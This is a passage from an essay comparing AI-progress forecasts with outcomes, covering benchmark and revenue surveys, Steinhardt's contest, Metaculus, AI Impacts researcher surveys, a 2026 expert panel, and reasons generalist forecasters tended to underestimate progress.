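Two of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, so some respondents had much better information than others. Even allowing for that, the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result is slightly uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

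Among the tests, the largest forecasting error was on Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Some respondents who explained their answers had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because showing that skill would invite scrutiny.

They also underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Cotra, who came third overall, also guessed too low, at $17 billion. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

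Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill.

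People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch notes that a long timeline doesn't require slow progress on tests. Erdil and Lifland can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much can be inferred from them about AI replacing human workers, so accurate score forecasts are weak evidence of whose timeline is right.

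### Steinhardt's contest and Metaculus

Earlier forecasts were also too low. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They expected the best model in June 2022 to score about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were about 50% and 68%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in Steinhardt's follow-up for 2023 underestimated progress again, and that experts underestimated it even more. In the tournament, however, experts did better than superforecasters. Neither group has been consistently more accurate, and both have usually underestimated progress.

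Steinhardt's later forecasts improved. In mid-2022 he published predictions for the following summer. The true MATH score landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his forecast was a little too high. The true MMLU score landed at the 66th percentile, so that forecast was a little too low.

Metaculus has a longer record. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions there about AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on tests and too much growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

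Models did better than the forecasters expected with less computation than they expected, so the forecasters must have underestimated how much researchers would get out of each unit of computation. The same error did the most damage to Cotra's model. The Metaculus crowd made this error even though they had no theory that depended on algorithmic progress, so combining many people's views did not protect them from it. They had little reason to expect it, because few people were measuring algorithmic progress in 2019.

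Forecasts were not clearly worse on the questions that resolved in about two years than on those that resolved within a year. Both periods are short compared with most AI timelines.

The annual State of AI Report also combines many sources and includes about ten predictions for the coming year. State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018. Its writers, who grade themselves, judged 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. They did best on what AI companies would do and worst on investment and geopolitics, and they attribute many misses to timing. In 2023, they predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training one model within a year. Like Cotra's similar forecast, this was too early.

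### Three surveys of researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. They asked when "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines would be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey and compares it with the earlier two.

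| Survey | 50% chance of machines better at every task | 50% chance of every occupation being automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2140 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Within months of the 2022 survey, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and some of the survey's answers were out of date. Specialists already knew about the models behind ChatGPT, and GPT-3 had been public for two years, so researchers could have made a large part of the 13-year revision earlier.

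The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than the year of the survey did. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as they can do every task better than people. Yet researchers surveyed in 2023 put the two dates 69 years apart, and those surveyed in 2022 put them 104 years apart. Respondents were probably thinking of different obstacles in each case, or picturing AI in general for one question and particular jobs for the other. Either way, readers should not treat 2047 as a careful estimate, even though 2,778 people contributed to it.

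Averaging thousands of answers removes individual errors but not errors that most respondents share. The 13-year shift suggests that most of them misjudged how far existing methods would go.

### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge's proof with Anthropic's models, which Aaronson reported in November 2026, came a year after the panel's report and 14 years before the deadline. The 60% forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.16, but a single probability for 2040 doesn't show whether the experts expected a proof so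 soon.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

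The panel also forecast what METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The panel's forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, because going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings and the panel allowed a little over eight months for them. That was the rate until 2024. At the four-month doubling time that METR had measured since then, the horizon would have been over six hours by the end of 2026. The experts' longer-range forecast was even more cautious. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, though eight hours is only another 1.2 doublings from their end-of-2026 figure. At seven months each, those doublings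 would take until about September 2027. Superforecasters gave 2028.

### The same questions side by side

The table sets single-theory forecasts beside eclectic ones on questions that both kinds of forecaster answered. The dates and definitions don't always match exactly.

| Question | Single-theory forecast | Eclectic forecast | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI win Olympiad gold by 2025? | Yudkowsky over 16%, Christiano under 8% | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Gold in July 2025 | Yudkowsky |
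| Cost of the largest training run | Cotra: $1 billion by 2025 | Superforecasters: $35 million by end of 2024 | About $390 million in 2024, $490 million in 2025 | Cotra |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | Cotra: 2 to 3.5 years | Superforecasters: 1.6 years, for image classifiers | About 9 months | Superforecasters |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | AI 2027: 85% by mid-2025 | AI Digest: 88% by end of 2025 | 74.5%, then 80.9% | AI Digest, slightly |
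| AI revenue at the end of 2025 | AI 2027: $18 billion at the leading company | AI Digest: $16 billion at three companies | About $20 billion and $30.4 billion | AI 2027 |
| Public attention to AI in 2025 | AI 2027: rises | AI Digest: 2% call technology the top problem | Little or no rise | Neither |
| 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | Four-month trend: over 6 hours | Panel: 3.4 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open, but the panel is probably too low |
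| When will AI match human experts? | AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Panel: AGI in 2047 to 2050 | Neither has happened | Open |

Single-theory forecasters were closer on three of the six settled questions, and eclectic forecasters were closer on two. The table can't show which approach is better in general, because the questions aren't a random sample. They are the ones on which a well-known theorist happened to publish a number. Theorists with bad records, such as Markram or the early symbolic AI researchers, are missing because there was no tournament to compare them with. The AI 2027 forecasters also had a few months more information about 2025 than most AI Digest respondents, and the two groups largely shared a worldview.

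The size of the errors is more informative than their number. When forecasters who combined many sources were wrong about AI, their forecasts were nearly always too low, sometimes by a factor of ten. Cotra and the AI 2027 team erred in both directions.

### Why the generalists ran low

One reason is the kind of base rate they used. Superforecasters learn from experience to ask how often similar things happen, and for most world events the answer is "rarely". In Hadshar's summary of the tournament, teams that doubted advanced AI would arrive soon pointed out that past forecasts of it had a poor record. The forecasts by Simon, Minsky and Good did fail. But a history of failed predictions is evidence about the predictors as well as about the technology, and it did not show how fast test scores were rising in 2022.

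A base rate also can't account for all of their scepticism. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing except that nobody built AGI in the 66 years from 1956 to 2022. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, gives the chance of a first success in the next *k* years after *n* years without one:

*k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1) = 8 ÷ 75 ≈ 11% by 2030

The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. Requiring Bostrom's agreement makes the event somewhat less likely, but hardly ten times less. The superforecasters seem to have held their own view that the excitement of 2022 would fade, as earlier excitement had.

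The useful base rate for a growing quantity is its growth rate. Training costs were rising, so the participants who thought costs were stable at $10 million would have done better with the trend rule, which needs no judgment.

The other reason is that many of them knew little about the field. Some started from outdated chip prices and unknowingly forecast that computing would cost more in future than it already did. Their long-range answers were also inconsistent. In a survey at the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the second period includes the first. When Hadshar put their forecasts of computing costs and spending into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters rejected the model, so this result doesn't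 contradict their 3.75%, but the gap shows that little of their doubt came from the inputs they had been asked about.

Experts might have corrected these errors, but only five or six of the tournament's AI specialists answered the questions on computing, and four months of debate changed few minds.

Superforecasters' defenders can reply that the same caution served them well elsewhere. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and superforecasters less so:

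| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Someone who always believed the enthusiasts would have done better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on these. Nobody knew in 2022 which of the two AI would resemble, and a rule that works on average will still be wrong in some cases. Superforecasters also remain hard to beat on general questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 their Brier score on a mixed set of questions was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI system (lower is better). AI systems are catching up, though. On ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasters, the median member of the public fell from second place, behind only the superforecasters,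 to 22nd in the year to October 2025.

The reply is a good defence of superforecasters in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about AI. Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about long-term risks, so the tournament gives no reason to prefer the long-range views of its best short-range forecasters.

Superforecasters have at least changed their minds faster than the experts. In the 2026 panel, the institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters moved up 0.39 points to 7.89, and experts moved up 0.20 points to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, though they were far more doubtful in 2022.

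The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. If Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, the superforecasters' 1% forecast will score 0.98 and the AI experts' 9% forecast will score 0.83. If he doesn't, both will score under 0.01.
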